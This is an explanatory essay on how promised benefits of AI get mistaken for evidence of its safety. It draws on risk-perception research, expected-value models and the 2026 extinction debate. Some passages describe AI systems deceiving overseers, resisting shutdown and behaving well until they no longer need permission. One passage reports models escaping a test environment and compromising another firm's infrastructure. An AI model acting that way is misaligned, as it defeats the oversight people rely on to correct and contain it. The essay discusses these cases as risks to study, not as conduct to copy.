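# Why people hear claims about AI benefits as evidence that AI is safe

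## Benefit claims and safety claims in the debate over AI

People tend to judge useful technologies as less dangerous than useless ones. Psychologists first recorded this tendency in the 1970s, when they asked people to rate everyday hazards. It seems odd, because a technology can be both useful and harmful, as when a drug cures one illness and causes another. The same tendency may affect the debate over artificial intelligence, in which some researchers warn that AI could kill everyone and some of its promoters respond that it will cure diseases.

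One such answer came in June 2023, a month after several hundred AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for the world to take the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026), so the warning came partly from the people building the technology.

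Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, published an essay titled *Why AI Will Save the World*. The first fear he addressed was that AI will kill humanity. He wrote that the myth of Prometheus presumably exists to make people take new dangers seriously, and he acknowledged that fire can burn down a city, but he said the myth leaves out "the far greater upside of most – all? – new technologies". Earlier in the essay, he had promised new medicines and ways to solve climate change, and had called the spread of AI a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear".

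A quick reader could mistake this for a reason to think that AI will not kill anybody. Andreessen partly concedes that it isn't one when he grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often the same technologies that did enormous good. His argument about the danger comes a paragraph after the fire. He calls fear of killer AI a "category error" because AI is not alive. Evolution never primed it to fight for survival, he says, people own and control it, and it has no more goals of its own than a toaster. This argument does bear on whether AI will kill us, though it may well be wrong. The usual worry is about a system that deceives its overseers and resists being switched off, and a system doesn't have to be alive to do either.

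### Three different claims

Exchanges like this one conflate three claims: that the benefits of AI are large, that the danger is small, and that the benefits are worth the danger. A person can hold any one of them and reject the others. Someone might expect AI to cure most cancers and then kill everybody a decade later. Someone else might think AI is useless and harmless.

Whether the benefits of AI are worth the danger depends on what philosophers and engineers call acceptable risk, the highest chance of harm worth accepting for a given benefit. A bigger benefit raises the acceptable risk but doesn't by itself change how likely the harm is.

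A rough calculation shows the difference between a benefit claim and a safety claim. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose that AI would end those deaths, and that a ten-year delay would postpone the cure but remove all danger of extinction. The delay would then result in 100 million cancer deaths. Going ahead with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive would result in 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their chance), slightly fewer than the delay. At a 10% chance, the expected deaths rise to 800 million, far more than the delay. Both suppositions are crude, and the calculation leaves out future generations. But the promised cure is the same in both cases, so the results differ only because the chance of catastrophe differs, and that chance has to be estimated from something other than the promised cure.

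Andreessen's remarks about fire support the claim that the benefits of AI are large and, read charitably, the claim that they are worth the danger. Only his remarks about toasters support the claim that the danger is small.

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) argued more bluntly for going ahead in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that AI can fix common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called those preventable deaths a form of murder. This argument about the harm of waiting is serious if the danger is small. Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), judged that he would have made a powerful case that slowing down is riskier than innovating if he had stopped there. Instead, he went on to list enemies, including "existential risk", which he described as one of the names of a sixty-year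 campaign of demoralization. He did not weigh the lives he wanted to save against any estimate of the danger. The argument still circulates, and on January 1, 2026, the firm reposted a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

### Replies to the warnings of 2026

The extinction argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping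 superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control. Axios observed that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, a comparison that concerns acceptable risk and doesn't establish whether the 10% estimate is accurate.

The best-known replies that month did not appeal to cures. President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction and that his worry was losing the AI race to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A few days later he called fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and assured a hall of technology executives, over a speakerphone, that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday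 fears*).

These are flat assertions that the danger is small. Whether or not they are correct, they address the question that Coxon and Hubinger raised. Huang's claim only extends to 2030, though, and a zero chance by then is compatible with a large one by 2036, the period Hubinger was talking about. Trump's remark about China is a different sort of claim, closer to Andreessen's about lost lives, because it describes a harm from slowing down.

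The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued against the warnings at greater length. According to Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker describes his main contribution as a set of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Alexander, a blogger who takes the extinction argument seriously, calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable, but their dispute is still about how dangerous AI is.

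The heads of AI companies constantly mention cures, but often with a warning. In a podcast from the World Economic Forum, Amodei says that AI will help cure cancer and may help eradicate tropical diseases, then adds, "But there are these immense and grave risks." His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the possible benefits at length without offering them as evidence of safety. In an interview that Axios cites, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that by October 2026 AI companies' own warnings had grown to include proposals to coordinate on slowing AI progress. Fortune describes Elon Musk as consistently painting a utopian picture of AI's future, yet he has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%. Ibrahim told Fortune that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing.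 So people can be enthusiastic about the benefits without denying the danger, at least when their work involves thinking about both.

Critics of the industry see the promise of cures as a way to avoid debating AI's risks. *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, an April 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, describes the reasoning they object to. If superintelligent AI can cure cancer, then anyone who wants to slow it down, even because of its serious risks, is letting people die. This is a fair description of Andreessen's manifesto but a poor one of Amodei's position. Near the start of the episode's transcript, a clip of Amodei has him promising help with cancer and tropical diseases in nearly the same words as in the World Economic Forum recording, but without the sentence about grave risks, and Altman speaks next.

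The guest on that episode, the physician Emilia Javorsky, argues that superintelligence will not deliver a cure for cancer in the way its promoters describe. If she is right, the benefits are smaller than advertised and less risk is acceptable, but the chance that AI kills everyone does not change. A listener who concluded that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe because it won't cure cancer would be making the same mistake as Andreessen's readers, in reverse.

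People can argue that AI's benefits justify its risks without playing down those risks. A writer in The Argument who is less convinced than a colleague by arguments about human extinction still holds that AI carries greater risks than any other technology. The writer reasons that disruptive technologies are worth it when they improve living standards.

### Affect and the inverse relation

Psychologists have a possible explanation for why people hear claims about benefits as claims about safety, which they developed by studying older technologies such as nuclear power.

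Ask a man how dangerous nuclear power is, on a scale from 1 to 7, and his answer is his *perceived risk*. It is a rating, and he may have no particular probability in mind. Ask him how useful nuclear power is and the answer is his *perceived benefit*. When researchers collect such answers for many technologies, they find that people give lower risk ratings to the things they consider more beneficial, and higher risk ratings to the things they consider less so. This is the *inverse relation*. What makes it strange, as Slovic, Peters and colleagues point out in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, is that in the world outside people's heads risk and benefit tend to rise together. (Presumably that is because nobody keeps a technology that is both dangerous and useless.)

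*Affect* is a quick feeling that something is good or bad. It is weaker than fear or joy, and a person may not notice it. Slovic and colleagues ask readers to observe how quickly they react to the words "treasure" and "hate". The phrase "nuclear power" also produces a quick feeling. One person thinks of Chernobyl, another of clean air and a steady supply of electricity, and each has a good or bad feeling before weighing accident rates against the electricity produced.

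The *affect heuristic* is the shortcut of using one feeling about something to judge both its benefits and its risks. Someone who likes nuclear power therefore rates its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it does the opposite. The shortcut saves effort, which matters when a careful answer would take a week of research.

If people use the affect heuristic, telling them that nuclear power supplies a great deal of energy should make them feel better about it overall and think it less risky, even if they hear nothing about reactor accidents or waste. People make a *benefit-to-safety inference* when they lower their estimate of a technology's danger because they have heard that it is useful. The heuristic should work just as well in the other direction, so that bad news about safety makes nuclear power seem less useful.

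Slovic and colleagues give a medical example of how people can experience this. Men in counseling about a screening test for prostate cancer recognized that the information they were hearing was unfavorable to the test. Some still had good feelings about prevention and concluded that the benefits "must outweigh the risks". The word "must" indicates that they were inferring this, since nobody had shown them that it was true.

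The psychologists regard quick feelings as an efficient and mostly reliable guide that kept our ancestors alive, and they think careful analysis depends on them. They also say these feelings can mislead people, either because something doesn't produce a feeling in proportion to its importance or because someone, such as an advertiser, deliberately manipulates the feeling.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues noticed the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in 1978, in one of the earliest studies of how people perceive risk. According to Slovic and colleagues, its significance wasn't appreciated until 1994, when Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked it to how much people liked or disliked what they were judging. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what they told people about a technology's benefits or risks and measuring whether their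 judgment of the other changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky later brought the affect heuristic into the online writing about rationality that was formative for many people in AI safety. He is also among the most prominent people arguing that AI is likely to kill everyone, so the idea reached that audience through someone who had taken a side in the dispute. He had no part in the experiments, which concerned other technologies.

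The affect heuristic may explain the exchanges over AI, but that hypothesis is still untested, and reading essays will not settle it. Andreessen's essay does not show what his readers concluded about their chances of survival, and some may have sensibly taken him to mean that a small danger is worth running. A speaker who praises AI and denies its dangers may not be going by feeling either. Basu attributes Trump's enthusiasm to the race with China, the data centers and the booming stock market, a list that could fit either the affect heuristic or ordinary political interest. Someone might also hold both views for a single considered reason, such as a belief that people will keep AI under control, which would make it both more useful and less dangerous.

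The hypothesis also has to apply to people who dislike AI. Axios reports that Americans were already souring on it over jobs, power bills and data centers long before most of them had heard estimates of the odds of extinction. If they use the affect heuristic, a woman angry about her electricity bill should find extinction more believable and a cancer cure less so, with no new evidence about either. Andreessen's complaint about Prometheus is essentially that people make this error, letting fear of a technology make them overlook its benefits. He could be right about that and still be wrong about the danger. To test whether hope lowers people's estimates of the risk, or fear lowers their estimates of the benefits, researchers would have to give some people the promise of cures or the warning, give others neither, and then ask everyone separately how much good they expect from AI and how likely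 they think a catastrophe is.

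## When a benefit is evidence about danger and when it is not

Someone who hears that AI will cure cancer and concludes that it is less likely to kill everyone may be reasoning correctly. A benefit can be evidence about a danger, just as a clean dining room is some evidence that a restaurant's kitchen is clean. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

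Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, so that out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 end in catastrophe and 900 do not. AI cures the major diseases first in 80% of the futures that end in catastrophe. (In the rest, the catastrophe comes too soon.) In the futures without a catastrophe, AI cures them 90% of the time. If the cures arrive, that leaves 80 futures in which a catastrophe follows and 810 in which it doesn't, so the chance of catastrophe is 80 out of 890, or about 9%.

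The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 90%, or about 0.89. A ratio of 1 would leave the estimate at 10%, so a ratio of 0.89 barely changes it. To lower the estimate to 1%, cures would have to be eleven times as likely in the safe futures as in the catastrophic ones. If 90% of the safe futures had cures, only about 8% of the catastrophic ones could have them. Anyone who treats a cure as strong evidence of safety is assuming a difference roughly this large, and needs to explain why an AI that was going to kill everybody would so rarely cure anything first.

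A promise of cures is weaker evidence about AI's danger than an actual cure. Marc Andreessen would presumably have written the same essay about new medicines whether or not AI was going to end badly, because he had no way of knowing. The likelihood ratio for his essay is therefore very close to 1, and his promises about medicine should hardly change a reader's estimate of the danger.

### What a larger benefit does change

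Benefits matter for deciding whether to build AI. Suppose B is the value of a good outcome and L is the loss from a catastrophe, both compared with not building it. If the chance of catastrophe is p, building AI has an expected gain of (1 − p) × B and an expected loss of p × L. The gain is larger when p is below B/(B + L), so someone who goes by expected value would accept any risk below that fraction.

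If L is 9 and B is 1, the acceptable risk is 1/10, or 10%. Doubling B to 2 raises it to 2/11, about 18%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% should refuse the first gamble and take the second, although the chance is 15% in both.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and suggests that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk for an AI that threatens the human species. He doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of AI. In the formula, his bound would be right if extinction were about ten million times as bad as a good outcome is good.

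In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the benefits of AI against the risk. He imagines a society that decides once whether to adopt AI. If it does, there is a one-time probability, δ (delta), that everyone dies immediately. If they survive, consumption per person grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones adds up everyone's wellbeing over time, counting later years for less, and finds the highest δ at which adopting AI still gives a higher total than not adopting it.

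The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off, which economists describe with the coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 2, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling, and in Jones's calibration the average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. A future without AI then scores 325 in the model's units and a future with faster growth from AI scores 341.7, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the future with AI scores 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

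| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk with faster growth only | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Cures are worth so much more than growth in the last two rows because they are, in Jones's words, "in the same units" as extinction. Both affect whether people stay alive, and being alive does not lose value the way a tenth car does. When risk aversion is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. So Andreessen is right to emphasize medicine if he wants to argue that the risk is worth taking. But halving the death rate does not change δ, the actual risk.

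The size of the risk can easily determine whether AI is worth using. In a simpler model in the same paper, AI carries a constant risk for each year that people use it. With risk aversion at 1 and a risk of 1% a year, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years, accept a one in three chance of extinction and become 55 times richer. With the same growth but a risk of 2% a year, the best policy is to shut it down immediately. Jones says that the 1% and the 2% are "completely made up". That is reasonable in a paper about how the trade-off works, but somebody still has to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

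In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of AI, arrives at a far higher acceptable risk. He notes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If p is the chance of extinction, building superintelligence raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. This is the fraction B/(B + L) again, with 1,360 years to gain and 40 to lose. If AI added only 20 years, the same calculation would give 33%.

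The 97% depends on large moral assumptions. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, so L leaves out the loss of all future generations. In his first model, a year of life in the distant future also counts as much as next year. He later adds discounting and risk aversion, which make him more cautious. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

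Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. He assumes that the chance of catastrophe starts at some level and falls steadily with safety work. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is in about 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6%. If the benefit is infinite because nobody who survives the launch ever dies, the best time comes sooner, at 9.1 years, when the risk is 19.2%. In this model, a bigger benefit slightly increases the danger people face, because it gives them a reason to launch sooner.

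Passing a safety test would lower the estimate. Bostrom imagines tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 1% risk passes 99% of the time and one with an 80% risk passes 20% of the time, so a pass is about five times as likely from the safer system. He acknowledges that such tests are much worse at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because those systems pass 90% and 80% of the time. The cures in the example above had the same two percentages, so on those assumptions a cure for every major disease would be about as informative as a test that can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

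### Reasons to take usefulness as evidence of safety

The 80% and 90% figures were only assumptions, and for several reasons, cures might be much rarer in the futures that end badly.

One argument is that a useful AI has to be controllable. A system that ignored its instructions would be no good at designing drugs, so every useful system is some evidence that its makers can control it. But this makes catastrophe much less likely only if the same control would stop the AI from killing people, and would last as AI becomes more powerful. An AI with aims of its own would have good reason to design the drugs anyway, since people would respond by giving it more computers and more trust. It would be just as useful as an obedient AI until it no longer needed anyone's permission. Useful systems have also already escaped their limits. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised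 part of another company's infrastructure, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. So usefulness is reasonable evidence that an AI understands what people ask for, but poor evidence about what it would do if nobody could stop it.

A different argument is that valuable technologies attract spending on safety. In an interview quoted in *AI normal technology* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of cars. For the first few decades, people thought safety was the driver's responsibility. Once they began to hold manufacturers responsible, building cars with very poor safety engineering no longer made business sense. A company with a valuable product can lose a lot from accidents, and it has plenty of money to spend on preventing them.

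This argument works only if the people who design the product also pay for the harm, and if the harm comes in amounts small enough for them to learn from. Car crashes meet both conditions, but human extinction meets neither, since it would happen only once and no lawsuit could follow. The legal scholar Noam Kolt thinks the market is already failing on harms far less severe than extinction. He observes that nobody asks civil engineers to build "safe bridges", because safety is part of building a bridge, whereas AI developers generally underinvest in safety and treat it as an afterthought (Kolt, 2024).

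US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) allows for the possibility that much of the spending would achieve nothing, and still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases it considers. The exceptions are mostly cases in which the danger is small and spending does little to reduce it. The average across his simulations is above 8%, and he concludes that the world is "very likely underinvesting". Anyone who can look up what a company spends on safety doesn't need to infer it from the value of the product.

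AI could also make people safer by reducing other dangers. Noy and Uher (2022) note in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* that AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, or limit the damage from a solar flare. Bostrom expects a superintelligence that shares human aims to reduce such dangers too. These benefits don't make AI itself less likely to cause a catastrophe, but they might lower the overall chance of one, which is what most people care about.

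The premise that AI removes more danger than it adds depends on how much it adds. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Noy and Uher quote, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from an engineered pandemic and 0.01% from a natural one. His definition includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. On those figures, an AI that abolished pandemics but reduced no other risk would remove about three percentage points of risk and add ten. Someone who put the risk from AI at 1% would conclude that the same AI removes more risk than it adds. The argument therefore cannot show that AI is safe, because it already depends on an estimate of the danger.

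A benefit can still affect when to go ahead. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than a year of exposure to non-AI risks adds. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He also found it worrying that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to accept an even higher risk.

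The most familiar argument is from experience. Hundreds of millions of people use AI and almost all of them come to no harm, so perhaps it will stay harmless. People come to trust aircraft and painkillers in the same way, and this reasoning works when the future resembles the past. Noy and Uher object that the risk from AI is unprecedented, so nobody can reliably extrapolate it from historical data the way they can the risk from volcanoes.

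Even without that problem, a clean record can be weaker evidence than it looks. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* exploded in 1986. As Price recounts, NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights were almost certain if the managers had met their target, but they still had a 79% chance if the engineers were right. After those flights, someone who had at first found the two figures equally believable should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance of being right. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the rocket boosters argued for hours that the rubber seals would be dangerous in the cold, and what they knew about the seals was far stronger evidence than the flight record.

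A more powerful version of a technology can also behave in ways its makers didn't expect. The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific in 1954. According to Nielsen, the designers expected six megatons and got fifteen, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Years of harmless chatbots are good evidence about chatbots, but how much we can learn from them about superintelligence depends on whether the dangerous behavior would appear in weaker systems first, which is one of the main disagreements in this debate.

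### Greater capability raises both

There is also a good argument that benefits are evidence of danger. An AI clever enough to cure every major disease is clever enough to do many other things. Jones imagines a data center full of Nobel-caliber biochemists that could presumably find cures for cancer but could also invent a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox. In his earlier paper, Jones says that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same circumstances in which it could greatly raise living standards.

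In a variation on the first example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will always be too weak either to cure the major diseases or to kill everyone. If it becomes strong enough, it will cure the diseases and then have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The overall chance of catastrophe is 10%, as before. Once AI cures the diseases, we know it isn't too weak, so the estimated chance of catastrophe doubles to 20%.

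Someone who was already sure that AI would become very powerful would learn nothing from the cures, which would only confirm what they expected. A powerful AI might also help with safety research, as Bostrom hopes. Noy and Uher mention that even AI that isn't generally intelligent could cause a biological or nuclear disaster.

Still, benefits are probably more closely linked to capability than to control. An uncontrolled AI could easily cure diseases before doing anything terrible, whereas an AI too weak to help much with medicine would have trouble wiping out humanity by itself. If so, the likelihood ratio for a cure may well be above 1, and somebody who has just seen AI cure cancer should be a little more worried. If AI fails to cure cancer because it isn't clever enough, that is mildly reassuring, but a failure because clinical trials take ten years isn't evidence either way.

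### Whether useful things are more dangerous in general

Slovic and colleagues hold that risk and benefit tend to rise together in the world. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) support this view in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They argue that very beneficial activities may be high or low in risk, but activities with little benefit are unlikely to be very risky, because if they were, "they would be proscribed".

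A benefit can be evidence of danger even if usefulness and danger are unrelated to begin with. Imagine equal numbers of inventions that are useful and dangerous, useful and safe, useless and dangerous, and useless and safe. At first, you can't tell from an invention's usefulness whether it is dangerous. Then governments ban everything that is useless and dangerous. Half of the remaining useful inventions are dangerous and none of the remaining useless ones are, so the ban alone has created a correlation of 0.5 between usefulness and danger. This happens because people accept risks in exchange for benefits. They put up with cars because cars are useful, but they would not put up with something useless that killed as many people.

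The argument is plausible, but Finucane and colleagues don't test it. They illustrate it with a diagram of a "hypothesized relationship" that isn't based on data. The ban is also incomplete. Cigarettes are legal in most countries, though participants in their own experiment rated them as very risky and almost useless. In a later replication, *Risky therefore not beneficial*, Efendic (2021) makes the more defensible claim that risks and benefits are "sometimes even positively correlated". That is enough to show that a person can't simply infer one from the other.

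People mostly ban technologies after seeing what they do, so this selection hasn't yet happened to superintelligence, which nobody has built. Superintelligence could still turn out to be any of the four kinds of invention, including the useless and dangerous kind. The fact that surviving technologies are often both useful and dangerous is therefore no reason to think that superintelligence will be both. Nor is it reassuring that society doesn't allow very dangerous things, because society removed many of those things after they hurt people. Governments could ban superintelligence in advance if they believed a forecast that it was too dangerous. But if they waited for the kind of evidence that got other technologies banned, and the forecast was right, everyone would be dead before they could ban it.

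## Rating studies of everyday hazards and technologies

To find out how people think risk and benefit are related, researchers can ask them to rate a long list of items, such as bicycles and surgery, on both. They then calculate the correlation between the two sets of ratings. A correlation of −1 means that benefit falls in a straight line as risk rises, 0 means that there is no linear pattern, and +1 means that the two rise together in a straight line. A negative correlation is also called an inverse relation.

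### The 1978 study and its replications

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies. One group judged only the risks and another only the benefits. Each person ranked the items, gave the lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky as the lowest received a 20.

Across all 30 items, Fischhoff and colleagues reported little systematic relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, so the study is much weaker support for the inverse relation than its reputation suggests. Researchers often credit it with discovering that relation, and Frank (2022), in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, describes it as having found a negative correlation. Some of the items do fit that description, since people rated nuclear power as very risky and not very beneficial, and vaccinations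 as very beneficial and not very risky.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans, keeping the original wording as far as they could. They told the people judging benefits to ignore the risks: "Your job is to assess the gross benefits, not the net benefits". The order of the items had barely changed in 35 years, with a rank correlation between the old and new ratings of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit.

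Average risk and average benefit were not inversely related either. Their correlation was about 0.07, which is practically zero and slightly positive. Smoking fits the expected pattern, with ratings of 56 for risk and 13 for benefit, but fire fighting (56 and 59), police work (54 and 61) and food coloring (17 and 17) don't.

Participants in both studies also said how many times safer each item would have to be before its risk was acceptable, or how many times riskier it could become. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this number to get the acceptable risk. In 2013, for example, the people who had judged risks gave motor vehicles a risk rating of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 6.3. In 1978 the acceptable risk was somewhat higher for more beneficial items, with correlations of 0.31 in one group and 0.42 in the other. Accepting more risk from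 a more beneficial item is a sensible trade and does not involve inferring that the item is safe. Fox-Glassman and Weber also failed to find this relation.

Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong thinks that studies of this design had too few items to detect an inverse relation. *Reply to decision letter #176* describes the group's plan to recruit 1,000 Americans and have a third of them rate both risk and benefit, so that it could compare each person's two ratings. In *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, Chambers (2022) accepted the plan as a registered report, a format in which reviewers judge a study's methods before anyone knows the results. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) have since set out to replicate both the 1978 study and its 2016 successor.

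The complaint about the number of items is only partly right. When researchers correlate averages, the sample size is the number of hazards, not the number of people. Toby Wise, who reviewed the Hong Kong plan, calculated that with its 14 items from the original list, the study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.68 or stronger, however many people took part. With 30 items, a result of 0.07 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.3 and +0.4, so Fox-Glassman and Weber could easily have missed a weak inverse relation but are unlikely to have missed a strong one.

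### Liking and disliking

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, linked the inverse relation to people's likes and dislikes. They measured the relation in two ways, called it robust and concluded that people confound risk and benefit in their minds.

Alhakami and Slovic also measured the distance between a person's two ratings. Suppose a woman who loves nuclear power gives it 2 for risk and 6 for benefit, and a man who hates it gives it 6 and 2. Both have a distance of 4. Somebody who doesn't care either way might give it 4 and 4, a distance of 0. According to Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Alhakami and Slovic found a U-shaped pattern, with large distances among people who felt positively or negatively about a hazard and smaller distances among people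 who were close to neutral.

The affect heuristic predicts this correlation, but so does the explanation that people judge the risk and the benefit first and then like whatever they judged favorably. A person who has concluded from the evidence that vaccines prevent a lot of disease and rarely hurt anyone will approve of vaccines. Their risk and benefit ratings will be far apart and their evaluation will be positive, but the feeling will be the result of the judgments. We can't tell from a correlation whether the feeling or the judgments came first.

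### Averages and individuals

Studies of the inverse relation report correlations from nearly −0.9 to nearly zero, partly because they use different levels of analysis. In the invented example below, four people rate four hazards from 1 to 7. Each cell shows the risk rating, then the benefit rating.

| Hazard | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Average | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
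| Vaccines | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | +1.0 |
| Trains | 1, 4 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 4, 7 | 3, 5 | +0.8 |
| Motorcycles | 7, 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 6, 1 | 5, 3 | −0.8 |
| Smoking | 5, 3 | 7, 1 | 7, 1 | 5, 3 | 6, 2 | −1.0 |
| Correlation down the column | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | |

The correlation down Ann's column is her *within-person correlation*. It is −0.6, a moderate tendency with exceptions. For example, she thinks trains are both safer and less useful than vaccines. Everyone else's correlation is also −0.6, but with different exceptions. Ben, for instance, thinks trains are riskier than motorcycles.

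Averaging cancels out these quirks. The four pairs of averages fall on a straight, downward-sloping line, so the *item-level correlation* is −1.0, even though nobody in the table treats risk and benefit as perfect opposites.

The *across-person correlation* measures how different people's danger and benefit ratings of a single hazard are related. For trains it is +0.8, because people who see more danger in trains also tend to see more benefit. For motorcycles it is −0.8, and the average over all four hazards is zero. The same 16 pairs of ratings can therefore support either the claim that the inverse relation is perfect or the claim that it is absent.

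The across-person correlation shows whether people who see more benefit in AI also see less danger in it. An item-level correlation mostly compares AI with other hazards, so it could be strongly negative even if AI's admirers and critics agreed about how dangerous AI is.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found a large difference between levels in real data. They asked 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35 about 64 activities, from taking cocaine to drinking tea, on scales from 1 to 7. Of these, 187 people rated both risk and benefit. The item-level correlation in that group was −0.85, while the within-person correlations of the same 187 people averaged −0.50. (The rest rated only one or the other, and their averages gave nearly the same item-level result, −0.86.)

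The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one rating that goes along with the other, which is 72% for −0.85 but only 25% for −0.50. The within-person correlations also varied widely (standard deviation 0.33), so the relation must have been very strong for some people and close to absent for others. Even so, −0.50 is a substantial correlation for an ordinary person's answers to a questionnaire.

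### Why the Swedish correlation is so much stronger

An item-level correlation of −0.85 is very hard to reconcile with the 0.07 that Fox-Glassman and Weber found, since both are averages over people. The choice of items may explain the difference. In a second study, Skagerlund and colleagues gave nearly the same questionnaire to 41 students and published the average rating for each activity. The students rated taking ecstasy (6.28 for risk, 1.65 for benefit) and taking cocaine as the riskiest, with smoking and shoplifting close behind. They rated reading as the safest (1.42 and 6.10), and drinking water was also near the bottom for risk.

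These answers show no obvious bias. Cocaine is more dangerous than water and, for most purposes, less useful. The list included several illegal activities, so bans had not removed the dangerous and useless items from it. A negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit across such a list could simply mean that people know which items are dangerous and of little use.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was also strongly negative within narrower groups of activities. In the first study it was −0.92 for health, −0.82 for social and economic activities and −0.76 for thrill-seeking. It was much weaker only for recreation, at −0.35.

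Twelve activities, including smoking, swimming, driving and vaccination, appear on both the Swedish and the American lists under roughly the same names. Across these twelve, the published average ratings of risk and benefit have a correlation of about −0.9 for the Swedish students and −0.3 for the Americans. Twelve items are too few for precise figures, but the gap is large, so the choice of activities can't be the only thing that affects the correlation.

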